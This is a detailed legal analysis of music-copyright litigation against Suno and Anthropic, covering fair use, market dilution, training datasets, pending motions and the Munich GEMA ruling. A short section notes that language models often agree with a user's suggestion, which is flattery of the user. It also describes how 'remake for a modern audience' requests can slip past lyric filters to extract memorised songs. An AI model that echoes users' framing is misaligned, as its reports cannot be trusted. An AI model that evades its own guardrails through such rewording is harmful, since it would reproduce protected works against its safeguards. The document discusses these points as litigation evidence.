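On 29 September 2026, three weeks before Reservoir sued, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine for court opinions to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. It trained the system on about 25,000 memos containing questions, many of which contractors had based on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in an opinion. The court held that copying 2,243 headnotes was not fair use (Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*).

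The Ross decision is bad for Suno because Ross lost even though its users saw only passages from public court opinions, never the headnotes. It lost because it had used the headnotes to build a rival service, which the court called "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, concluded that the judges cared about what the model was for, not about the training step. Suno also copied works to build a product that can compete with them.

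Headnotes are much less creative than songs, which helps Reservoir on the second factor. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) pointed out this difference in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, as one of several between Ross's case and those against chatbot makers.

Suno can reply that Ross's system produced nothing new. The court noted that the system "cannot generate original expression", according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). The judges also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A law firm that switched from Westlaw to Ross got much the same service, while a Suno user gets a song that didn't exist before.

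Commentators disagree about how far the reasoning in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* extends. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the copyright owners' view. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. California courts don't have to follow the ruling.

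The same appeals court had accepted much more extensive copying in April. In *ASTM v. UpCodes*, it found that a website was probably making fair use of technical standards by republishing them word for word, because the standards had become part of building codes. The owner of the standards had also failed to prove that the website took its market, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Evidence of lost business could matter just as much for Reservoir.

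### The hearings on song lyrics

Of the cases close to a decision, *Concord v. Anthropic* is the most similar to Reservoir's, since lyrics are part of a composition. The publishers have asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that training Claude on the lyrics to 499 songs was not fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic has asked for the opposite ruling. Lee sits in the same federal district as the judge in Reservoir's case.

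Lee heard the arguments on 21 October, the day Reservoir filed its two suits. She seemed open to Anthropic's defence and said "mash-up" lyrics from an AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Judges often press both sides at hearings, so these remarks are a poor guide to the result. On 5 November, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) still described the law on training as unsettled.

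A win for Anthropic would be of limited help to Suno, because Claude writes computer code, letters and much else, and few people pay for it mainly to get song lyrics, while Suno's whole business is songs. If Lee rules that even a general-purpose chatbot can't train on lyrics without permission, Suno will have a hard time arguing that a song generator can.

### Does an unlawful source taint the training?

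Suno admits taking audio from YouTube, which the labels call a notorious form of piracy, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Inspired by Anthropic's $1.5B book piracy payout, record labels accuse Suno*. The dispute is over whether obtaining the songs unlawfully would also make the later training unfair.

Alsup judged Anthropic's library of pirated books separately from its training. He held that Anthropic "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library" (quoted in BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic*). Later training on some of the books didn't excuse that library, though the training could still be fair use despite the piracy. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as part of the training use and judged them largely by that purpose. He thought piracy might count against Meta if its downloads had helped keep the pirate libraries running, but the authors had no evidence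 of that.

Reservoir would do better under Alsup's approach, because Suno's collection of ripped songs could infringe copyright by itself. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief against OpenAI that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. The Copyright Office thought such use should count against the developer but not settle the question by itself.

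Both sides can cite Supreme Court decisions on whether a defendant's bad faith weighs against fair use. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the court ruled against a magazine that had published extracts from a stolen manuscript of Gerald Ford's memoirs, and it took the magazine's conduct into account. In *Google v. Oracle*, it doubted whether bad faith matters at all.

Suno will argue that YouTube isn't a pirate library, because copyright owners put many of the recordings there themselves and anyone can listen for free. Reservoir can answer that permission to stream "Big Yellow Taxi" isn't permission to keep a copy, and that Suno could have bought a copy. At about a dollar a track, twenty million downloads would have cost $20 million. The stores' terms might not have allowed training, but buying the tracks would have put Suno in a position closer to Anthropic's with the books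 it purchased.

### Market dilution

Harm under the fourth factor usually means substitution, where people use the defendant's copy instead of paying for the original. Market dilution is a broader idea, in which a generator trained on songs might produce so many new ones that existing songs earn less, even if none of the new songs copies them.

Chhabria thought that this argument could often win the fourth factor for copyright owners. He reasoned that copyright exists to encourage people to create, and that an endless stream of machine-made competitors would weaken that encouragement. At a hearing before his ruling, he worried that an AI model might imitate the style of an unknown musician, "the next Taylor Swift", in a billion pop songs.

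Alsup rejected the argument, saying the authors might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing books. Chhabria answered that teaching children is nothing like making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works.

The main objection to the dilution theory is that copyright doesn't protect anyone from lawful competition. Many songwriters learned from Joni Mitchell and now compete with her for listeners, and she has no claim against them unless they copy her songs. But section 107 refers broadly to the effect of "the use" on a work's value, and these songwriters didn't have to make millions of permanent copies to learn.

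Suno could also argue that 1,050 songs among tens of millions made no real difference to its model, so copying them didn't cause any flood of new music. The Supreme Court made this argument harder in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, a 1994 case about 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", when it said that judges must consider the effect if such copying became widespread.

Publishers may have a small advantage over labels on this point. Section 114(b) allows imitations of recordings, so Suno can argue that Congress accepted competition from soundalikes. That argument doesn't work against publishers, because the section doesn't apply to compositions.

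In Ross's case, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and others filed a brief urging the Third Circuit to count dilution as a harm. In summarizing its holding, the court relied on Ross's plan to compete directly with Westlaw, a more conventional kind of harm.

### How much AI music competes with Reservoir's songs

The authors who sued in *Kadrey* lost because they lacked market evidence, and Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) advises future plaintiffs to gather it. Reservoir can easily show that there is a lot of AI music. In November 2025, *Billboard* reported, based on a Suno investor presentation, that Suno's users were making about seven million tracks a day. According to PayAuthors, the labels' second complaint cites a Deezer report that AI-made tracks were more than half of the platform's daily new uploads in July 2026.

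These figures don't show that people listen to the tracks. In 2025 Deezer estimated that fully AI-generated tracks got about 0.5 percent of streams on its service, and that up to 70 percent of those streams were fraudulent, played by bots to collect royalties. The share may have grown. Deezer's numbers also cover every AI music tool, so Suno would be responsible for only some of the tracks.

Dilution should be easier to measure for streamed music than for books. Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to each song's share of plays, so every play of an AI track leaves less for the others. Reservoir earned $15.4 million in digital publishing income from April to June 2026. If AI tracks took 0.5 percent of a fixed pool, Reservoir would lose about $77,000 a quarter, or less where services refuse to pay for fraudulent plays. At 10 percent, the loss would be about $1.5 million.

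AI music may do more damage to the licensing of songs for films and advertisements. Loevy & Loevy's *Woulard v Suno Complaint* (2025), on behalf of independent artists, alleges that Suno competes directly in that business and in production music, streaming and lyric licensing.

The most specific claim of lost income comes from Poseidon Wave Media, the company behind the instrumental duo The American Dollar. It says the duo's licensing revenue has fallen by nearly 80 percent since Suno launched, according to Radio Facts. The complaint also says the revenue has been "nearly eliminated", Music Business Worldwide reported, which seems to imply a larger drop.

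Even if the duo's accounts confirm the fall, the timing doesn't prove that Suno caused it. Other AI generators appeared in the same period, and one duo's income can vary for many reasons. Television producers can replace instrumental background music with an AI track more easily than they can replace a song the audience knows.

Chhabria thought dilution was less likely to hurt famous authors, which is a problem for Reservoir because an advertiser who pays for "Papa Don't Preach" probably wants that song in particular. Reservoir's revenue was also growing when it sued. It might have grown faster without Suno, but Reservoir would need evidence of that, such as customers who chose an AI track instead or falling fees for its less famous songs.

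Suno will need evidence too. In *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that the defendant must address the fourth factor because it bears the burden of proving fair use.

### Lost licence fees

Reservoir cites Suno's deals with Warner, BMG and Believe as evidence that AI companies can license music for training. If so, Suno deprived Reservoir of a fee by copying its songs without a deal.

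This argument can become circular. Anyone who copies without a license avoids paying for one, so if a missed fee always counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favor the copyright owner. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a New York appeals court tried to avoid this by counting only fees lost in markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop.

Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training. Lee was also cautious in March 2025, when she denied the publishers an early injunction against Anthropic. According to Brittain (2025), she wrote that the publishers were asking her to define a licensing market before anyone had settled whether AI companies needed licences.

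The judges in Ross's case were more receptive. *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the trial judge's view that data for training legal AI systems was an obvious potential market. Mills reported that the Third Circuit found the market for headnotes as training text was "rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters was using the headnotes to train its own AI products, and the court didn't think a lack of licences to other companies meant there was no market.

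Mills goes too far in concluding from this that training is never fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court also relied on Ross's similar purpose and its competition with Westlaw.

Reservoir has better evidence than Thomson Reuters had, since Suno has signed licensing deals with other music companies. It can also cite *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against a service that let people share music files. The court said that a lack of harm to an established market doesn't take away a copyright owner's right to develop new ones. The music business is also used to licensing on a huge scale. ASCAP, which songwriters and publishers founded in 1914, licenses public performances of its members' songs in bulk.

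Suno can answer that it made the deals after training its early models, and partly to end lawsuits. Warner was one of the labels suing Suno until they settled in November 2025. A company might pay to end a case it expects to win. The deals may also cover much more than training, in which case they wouldn't show what a training licence alone is worth.

The Copyright Office said that unlicensed training should count against the developer where licences are available or likely to become available, but not where licensing is impractical. That view would help Reservoir, at least for recent models, because Suno has shown that it can license some large catalogues.

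### Fair use in the labels' case

The first fair use ruling on Suno's own training may come from the labels' case in Massachusetts, but probably not before the second half of 2027. Suno has relied on fair use there since August 2024. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), the first expert reports are due in January, and Judge Saylor has set a deadline of 22 June 2027 for motions that could decide the case without a trial, so neither side has filed its main fair use arguments. The experts could supply the kind of market evidence that was missing in *Kadrey*.

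On 30 October, Suno asked Saylor to pause the labels' second suit until he decides fair use in the first. It said the first case might settle whether its training was fair use and whether the labels' theory of market dilution is valid.

Rulings about chatbots could come sooner. Judge Sidney Stein in New York has fair use motions pending in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI. CCIA, a technology trade group that considers AI training to be fair use, calls those cases the most important opportunity yet to resolve the issue in *AI and Copyrights* (2026).

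A fair use ruling by Saylor, like his circumvention ruling, won't bind the judge in San Francisco, who has to follow only the Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit. But Saylor will have detailed evidence about how Suno built and trained its models, so a California judge would probably take his reasoning seriously. His reasoning would carry less weight on points specific to recordings, such as section 114(b).

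If Suno lost in Massachusetts, Reservoir might be able to use the result more directly. Under *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), a judge may stop a defendant from rearguing an issue it has already lost to a different plaintiff. Suno would argue that fair use of recordings and fair use of compositions are separate issues because the markets differ. If Suno won, it couldn't use the result against Reservoir in the same way, because Reservoir isn't a party to the labels' case.

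## What does Reservoir's same-day suit against Anthropic allege?

Reservoir accuses Anthropic of training its AI model Claude on the lyrics to 853 songs without permission. It filed this suit, No. 5:26-cv-12308, in the same federal court and on the same day as its suit against Suno. Both suits allege copyright infringement, circumvention of technical barriers and removal of copyright management information. The 853 songs include some by Joni Mitchell, Johnny Cash and Madonna, according to PayAuthors, so the two suits' song lists probably overlap.

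Published accounts of the complaint don't give a total. At the rates Reservoir used against Suno, the two DMCA counts would add about $2.1 million and $21.3 million to the $127.95 million maximum for infringement, for a total of roughly $151.4 million.

Anthropic had not responded to the complaint by 22 October. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the older case over lyrics, the company argues fair use and also that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's answers, PayAuthors reported.

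Reservoir listed the existing Concord and BMG suits against Anthropic as related cases. The court often assigns related cases to one judge, so Reservoir's suit against Anthropic may well go to Judge Eumi Lee, who has the other two. A different judge could then decide similar questions in Reservoir's suit against Suno, and the two judges might disagree.

### The two suits side by side

| | Reservoir v. Suno | Reservoir v. Anthropic |
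|---|---|---|
| Compositions | 1,050 | 853 |
| Material allegedly copied | Mainly recordings, with some lyrics as text | Lyrics as text |
| Product | Music generator | General-purpose text model |
| Alleged sources | YouTube, Deezer, Genius and other sites | Web crawls, Books3, The Pile, the Internet Archive |
| Main evidence | Suno's admissions in the labels' case, leaked code | Anthropic's admissions in the Concord case, its book downloads, Claude's answers |
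| Outputs | No output claim in PayAuthors' summary | Alleged reproduction by a recent Claude model |
| Maximum for infringement | $157.5 million | $127.95 million |
| Maximum for all three counts | About $186.4 million | About $151.4 million, at the same rates |

Reservoir may have left some songs, such as "So What", out of the Anthropic suit because they have no words. Instrumentals probably don't account for the whole difference of 197 songs, so Reservoir may also have dropped songs whose lyrics it couldn't find in any likely source.

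If "Big Yellow Taxi" is on both lists, Reservoir could collect one statutory award for it from Suno and another from Anthropic, because each company would be liable for its own copying.

### How the lyrics may have reached Claude

PayAuthors reports that Reservoir pleads every alleged route "on information and belief". Some are much easier to check than others. For each, Reservoir has to show that the dataset contained its lyrics and that Anthropic copied the dataset.

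Common Crawl is a non-profit that saves billions of web pages and gives the copies away. Reservoir alleges that these include pages from licensed lyrics sites, which pay publishers for the right to display the words. Common Crawl publishes an index of the addresses it has saved, so Reservoir can look up the page for "Both Sides Now" on each of these sites. Anthropic wrote in a 2021 research paper that more than half the text used to train some of its early models came from a heavily filtered version of Common Crawl.

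Filtering complicates this evidence. Developers try to remove low-quality pages, and their filters can also remove lyrics, whose short, repeated lines can look like low-quality text. C4, a widely used version of Common Crawl, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, which would remove most of a typical lyric. Reservoir would need to know which filters Anthropic used.

The Pile is a collection of 22 text datasets that EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, published at the end of 2020. Anthropic confirmed to Proof News in 2024 that it had used The Pile to train Claude, which is good evidence for that part of Reservoir's allegation. One of the datasets, YouTube Subtitles, consists of captions that people wrote for videos, and captions on music videos often contain the lyrics. But it covers only about 170,000 videos, a tiny part of YouTube, so it probably contains the lyrics to few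 of the 853 songs.

Books3, another part of The Pile, holds the text of nearly 200,000 pirated books. In the authors' case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup wrote that Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the company, downloaded Books3 in early 2021. A biography in Books3 might quote a few lines of a song, while a collection such as Joni Mitchell's 1997 book of lyrics and poems would contain many complete lyrics. Reservoir can search copies of Books3 for its songs. A match would be strong evidence that Anthropic copied the lyrics, though not that it trained a particular Claude model on them.

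The allegation involving the Internet Archive has the least public evidence behind it. The Archive keeps old web pages, scanned books and much else, and published accounts don't identify which of its collections Reservoir means.

Reservoir also points to the millions of books that Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries. Round Hill Music alleges more specifically that hundreds of the books from one library, LibGen, contained its lyrics and compositions, according to PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music sues Anthropic* (2026).

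Anthropic admitted in the Concord case that it trained Claude on the publishers' lyrics, and this admission may help Reservoir more than any of these datasets. If Anthropic picked up those lyrics just by collecting a huge amount of text, it very likely picked up "Ring of Fire" too. As with Suno, this inference is weaker for obscure songs.

The circumvention count fits less well with how Anthropic allegedly obtained the material. If Common Crawl saved a lyrics page and EleutherAI collected the captions, Anthropic didn't bypass any barrier on the original sites by downloading their copies. Reservoir would have a better claim if Anthropic's own software had bypassed a lyrics site's defences.

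### Asking Claude to remake a song

Reservoir alleges that a recent Claude model still reproduces its songs when asked for a remake. Round Hill used a similar test in August, asking Claude to rewrite three songs "for a modern audience". Claude's reply described the results as "same structure, same hooks reused with light rewording", according to Music Business Worldwide.

This kind of request may get past a filter designed to catch people who ask for the lyrics outright. The answer can also be good evidence that Claude was trained on the lyrics. When the user gives only the song's title, chance could explain a shared phrase in the answer, but not whole verses that follow the original almost line by line.

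The tester has to rule out other explanations. Claude can search the web in some of its products, so it might have found the lyrics online, or the user might have pasted them into the request. A careful tester would turn off search and supply only the title. As with Suno, the tester should also report failed attempts and try songs that the model couldn't have trained on.

Even a successful test usually can't show which dataset the lyrics came from, since the same lyrics appear on many sites. But if one site's transcription contained a misheard line and Claude repeated the error, the lyrics probably came from that site or from another that had copied it. In 2019, Genius used a similar clue to accuse Google of taking its lyrics, a message it had hidden in some of them by mixing straight and curly apostrophes.

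The remake could also infringe in its own right, even with new words, because copyright covers close adaptations as well as exact copies. But copyright doesn't protect titles, short phrases or the practice of repeating a chorus. A remake of "Papa Don't Preach" that kept only the title and the subject of a pregnant teenager would probably be lawful, though it might still suggest that Claude had learned the song.

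Claude's comment about the Round Hill songs adds little. Language models can judge their own work badly and often agree with a suggestion in the user's question. A court can compare the two sets of lyrics and decide for itself.

A test that fails to get lyrics out of Claude proves even less, because the model may refuse to repeat words it has memorised. Anthropic has guardrails, which are filters and training meant to stop Claude from giving out protected lyrics.

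### The first Concord suit

The publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in Nashville in October 2023 over roughly 500 songs, and the case later moved to California. They asked for an early injunction that would make Anthropic adopt effective guardrails and stop training future models on their lyrics, according to BakerHostetler's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*.

The two sides settled the part about guardrails in January 2025. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails, apply them to new models and investigate failures that the publishers reported, but it did not agree to stop training on lyrics.

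That March, Lee denied the publishers' proposed injunction against Anthropic, finding it too broad and unnecessary to prevent irreparable harm. She dismissed the claims that Anthropic was liable for infringement by Claude's users. The publishers had said that unidentified users might ask for lyrics, which wasn't enough to show that any user had infringed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). She also dismissed the CMI claim, but let the publishers try again.

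In October 2025, Lee let all the publishers' revised claims proceed. She accepted that Anthropic's guardrails could help show that it knew its users were getting protected lyrics from Claude, according to Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee rejects Anthropic's motion to dismiss parts of Concord Music's complaint* (2025) quotes the publishers' allegation that Anthropic earned money each time a customer requested their lyrics through its paid interface and again when Claude supplied them. The CMI claim survived because the publishers alleged that Anthropic had chosen algorithms that removed the information, according to Loeb & Loeb's later summary.

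Counting a safeguard against a company seems odd, since a developer with no filter would look less aware of the problem. Using a filter as evidence of knowledge became much less useful after the *Cox* decision in March 2026, because knowledge alone no longer creates liability. On 20 April the publishers dropped both claims over users' infringement in a *Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III* (2026). Reservoir's complaint, at least as PayAuthors summarises it, has no such claim.

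Anthropic could argue that Reservoir sued just after the three-year limit ran out. The publishers filed the first Concord suit on 18 October 2023, three years and three days before Reservoir sued, and Anthropic could say this widely reported case should have prompted a careful publisher to investigate. Reservoir can answer that a suit over other companies' songs didn't show that Anthropic had copied Reservoir's songs. It can also rely on any new copies Anthropic made for later models, such as Claude 3, which came out in March 2024.

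### The second Concord suit and the other publishers

In August 2025, the Concord publishers asked to add claims over Anthropic's use of the file-sharing system BitTorrent. They said they had learned of it from Alsup's rulings in the authors' case. Lee refused that October, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026).

The publishers filed a second suit in January 2026, over more than 20,000 songs, and sought more than $3 billion. They named Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Mann as defendants, according to Concord Music Group's complaint (2026). They argued that fair use was irrelevant to the torrenting because the torrenting was itself infringement. They also alleged that three Claude 4.5 models still reproduced their lyrics despite the guardrails, according to IPWatchdog's *Music Publishers File New Piracy Suit Against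 Anthropic* (2026).

Reservoir alleges that Anthropic used extraction tools to "clean" its training text and that these tools removed the copyright information. BMG made much the same allegation when it sued Anthropic in March over 493 compositions. BMG has since appeared among the companies that license music to Suno.

Round Hill followed on 17 August with a list of 500 works that it calls a representative sample. It cites a dataset of conversations that Anthropic published in 2022 to help researchers train AI models from human feedback, and it says Claude returns lyrics in some of them, according to Music Business Worldwide. Such examples would be useful evidence because Anthropic released them before anyone had sued. But they come from an early version of Claude, so they don't show what current models do.

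Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic later that month. The publishing arms of all three major music companies are now suing Anthropic, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic*. Reservoir's suit is at least the sixth by music publishers against the company.

Anthropic may challenge Reservoir's complaint on the grounds it used against BMG's. On 13 October it asked Lee to dismiss BMG's claim over the outputs of Claude models released after the first Concord suit. It argued that all six of BMG's examples came from tests that an investigator for the Concord publishers described in 2023, and that BMG says later models have stronger guardrails, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026). Reservoir's test of a recent model should help it avoid this problem if the complaint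 gives examples from Reservoir's own songs.

The motion also challenges BMG's CMI claim, citing the Ninth Circuit's September ruling against the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub*. In the first Concord case, Anthropic had already told Lee about the ruling the day after it came out, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). Anthropic also argues that BMG hasn't plausibly alleged that anyone removed CMI from its songs during training, or that Anthropic had the required state of mind. The motion doesn't ask Lee to dismiss BMG's claims over copying for training.

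### The ruling of 4 November

Two weeks after Reservoir sued, a judge dismissed claims in the second Concord suit but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The motions before the court were too narrow to give the defendants a complete victory, despite the headline.

Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the claim over Claude's outputs and the CMI claim, and Amodei asked it to dismiss the direct infringement claim against him personally, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*. The direct claim against Amodei concerns the torrenting, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). Neither motion challenged the torrenting claim against Anthropic itself, so that claim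 probably survives.

The court probably based its ruling on arguments in the motions. Direct infringement generally requires a defendant to have done the copying, and Alsup named Mann, not Amodei, as the person who downloaded Books3 and LibGen. The GitHub decision gave Anthropic an argument against the CMI claim that it didn't have when Lee let the similar claim proceed in October 2025. On outputs, the court may have wanted clearer examples from particular models, which Anthropic says BMG also lacks.

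The ruling probably does little harm to Reservoir's main claim, since neither motion argued that copying lyrics for training was lawful. Reservoir sued only the company, so it has no claim against Amodei to lose. Its allegations about outputs are more vulnerable. Reservoir should identify the songs, the prompts and the Claude model, and show the model's answers alongside the original lyrics.

The CMI count looks most at risk. Reservoir's best response is to focus on the extraction tools instead of Claude's answers, but it has pleaded Anthropic's use of those tools only on information and belief. Reservoir would help its case by showing that the pages for its songs carried a notice and that those tools normally delete such notices.

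Reservoir can still make these changes, because the federal rules let a plaintiff amend a complaint once without permission, up to 21 days after the defendant answers or moves to dismiss. If Anthropic challenges the complaint as it challenged BMG's, Reservoir may have to choose its amendments before Lee hears the BMG motion on 24 February 2027.

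## Who else is suing Suno, and where does Reservoir's case stand?

Reservoir's case has barely begun. As of early December 2026, no published account shows an answer, a motion or a timetable. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco has all five music cases against Suno in that court, including Reservoir's, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *UMG Recordings v. Suno*. The same blog lists three more cases before Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV in Massachusetts and one before Judge Wood in Illinois.

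Those nine cases don't include a New York suit by Poseidon Wave Media or a Massachusetts class action over musicians' voices and names. These are the main American suits, in order of filing:

| Filed | Plaintiffs | Subject | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Universal, Sony and Warner (since settled) | 560 recordings | Massachusetts, Saylor |
| June 2025 | Tony Justice and others | Independent artists' music | Massachusetts, Saylor |
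| October 2025 | David Woulard and others | Independent artists' recordings, songs and voices | Illinois, Wood |
| May 2026 | Poseidon Wave Media | 236 instrumental tracks | New York |
| August 2026 | Jason Isbell and others | Names, voices and identities | Massachusetts, Kelley |
| August 2026 | Round Hill | 500 songs so far | San Francisco, Lin |
| August 2026 | Gerencia 360 Music | 444 registered and 730 unregistered songs | San Francisco, Lin |
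| September 2026 | Universal and Sony | 60,202 recordings | Massachusetts, Saylor |
| October 2026 | Reservoir | 1,050 songs | San Francisco, Lin |
| November 2026 | Owners of rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music | Presley's and Eminem's tracks | Probably San Francisco, Lin |

The blog doesn't name Lin's five cases. Three must be the Round Hill, Gerencia and Reservoir suits, and the other two are probably the November suits.

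### The labels' two suits

The three major record companies sued Suno on 24 June 2024 and sued its rival Udio in New York the same day, according to Akin Gump's *Copyright Allegations Levied Against Music Generators* (2024). Warner has since settled, so UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026) lists only Universal's companies and Sony as plaintiffs.

The deadline for motions that could decide the case without a trial has slipped by ten months. In December 2025, Saylor set it for 14 August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025). It later moved to 9 April 2027, as Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* reported, and then to 22 June 2027.

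On 18 August 2026, Saylor let the labels add their circumvention claim but refused to let them add 61,026 recordings to the original 560. He suggested they file a separate, related suit instead. They did so a month later, over 60,202 recordings they had found by searching Suno's files. Nine Sony affiliates joined them as plaintiffs.

PayAuthors reported that the second complaint has separate infringement counts for recordings made before and after 1972, when federal copyright began to cover sound recordings. Congress gave the older recordings similar protection in 2018. A 1963 recording like Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" belongs in the older group. Reservoir doesn't need to divide its list this way because the list consists of compositions, which federal copyright has covered since the nineteenth century.

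On 30 October, Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. It said the two suits have the same claims, facts and defences, and that it is preserving the relevant data. According to PayAuthors, Suno also said the first case could settle whether section 1201 covers YouTube's rolling cipher.

No published account shows a ruling on that request. Suno's chances look good, because Saylor himself wrote in August that a parallel case could wait for the fair use decision. A pause would ease the pressure on Suno to settle, because the second suit accounts for almost all of the money at stake.

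### The publishers' suits

Round Hill, Gerencia and Reservoir share lawyers. Round Hill and Gerencia dropped Bright Data from their cases, leaving Suno as the only defendant in all three.

Groups that own music rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's tracks then sued Suno in November, according to *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026). They probably own rights in the songs rather than the recordings, because Sony owns most of Presley's recordings and a Universal label releases Eminem's. Presley wrote hardly any of his hits, so a suit over his songs would mostly concern songs written by other people.

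Suno may well make the same arguments against all of these publishers. Round Hill sued nine weeks before Reservoir, so Lin may rule on those arguments in Round Hill's case first. That ruling wouldn't bind Reservoir, but Lin would be unlikely to decide the same legal question differently a few weeks later.

### Independent musicians

Three of the suits by musicians are proposed class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. A judge has to approve the class before the case can proceed for the whole group.

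The country singer Tony Justice sued Suno on 14 June 2025, according to Law360's *Justice et al v. Suno, Inc* (2025). Suno challenged three of the four counts. In August 2026, Judge Saylor allowed the claims over outputs and stream-ripping to proceed. He dismissed only a claim under a Tennessee consumer law, which the plaintiffs said they had cited by mistake, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*.

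The lead plaintiff in the Illinois case, David Woulard, is a Chicago firefighter who writes and sings for the band Attack the Sound. Another plaintiff, Magnus Fiennes, composes the music for the BBC series *Death in Paradise*. Their law firm, Loevy & Loevy, filed copyright claims and claims under Illinois law. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting a person's voiceprint, and the plaintiffs say Suno extracted voiceprints from their singing without asking.

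Poseidon Wave Media belongs to the two members of The American Dollar, who write and record the duo's music. The company's *Complaint and Jury Demand for Damages for Copyright Infringement* (2026) alleges that prompts pointing to particular tracks repeatedly produced close matches.

The duo owns both its songs and its recordings, so it can sue over outputs that copy its melodies, unlike the labels with "Johnny B. Goode". But the duo has much less money for experts and lawyers than Reservoir.

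### The suit over voices and names

Jason Isbell, David Lowery and two other plaintiffs sued Suno in August 2026, accusing it of extracting and exploiting the attributes that identify a musician, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. Copyright doesn't cover those attributes, so the plaintiffs rely on right-of-publicity laws, which limit the commercial use of a person's name, voice or image.

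Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). It also argued that the four plaintiffs couldn't sue under the laws of states where they didn't live.

On 24 November the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that added 16 musicians and estates, including The Chicks. The complaint now relies on the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico, and on Illinois's biometric law. The next day, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss "in light of the new filing", according to *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026).

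Houghton's headline overstates the musicians' win. Suno's motion attacked a complaint that the plaintiffs had since replaced, so it no longer applied. Nothing in the account suggests that Kelley considered the free speech argument, and Suno can raise it again against the new complaint.

The case matters less to Reservoir than the copyright suits do, because a publisher doesn't own a singer's voice. If Suno imitated Johnny Cash's voice, any publicity claim would probably belong to Cash's estate.

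### GEMA v. Suno in Munich

The German collecting society GEMA's case against Suno has progressed further than any American plaintiff's. GEMA sued in Munich on 21 January 2025 after Suno did not respond to repeated requests to license GEMA members' songs, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. The court postponed its ruling from 12 June to 31 July 2026 for internal administrative reasons, according to Wieduwilt's (2026) *GEMA vs Suno verdict pushed from June to July 31, 2026*.

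GEMA's case covered the music, but not the lyrics, of six songs, including Alphaville's "Forever Young" and Boney M.'s "Rasputin". To get Suno to reproduce the songs, GEMA entered their titles, original lyrics and a musical style, using between four and 176 prompts per song, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026). The court found that models v3.5 and v4 had memorised the songs. It held Suno, not its users, responsible for the outputs because such simple prompts didn't control the details of the music.

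GEMA lost its alternative claim that Suno made the songs available to the public, which under German law means that people can get a work whenever they choose. The judges doubted that a song met this definition if it took up to 176 identical prompts to get it. GEMA still won under the broader right of communication to the public. CMS reports that GEMA also won the making-available claim, but SKW Schwarz's account is more detailed and draws on the full 137-page judgment.

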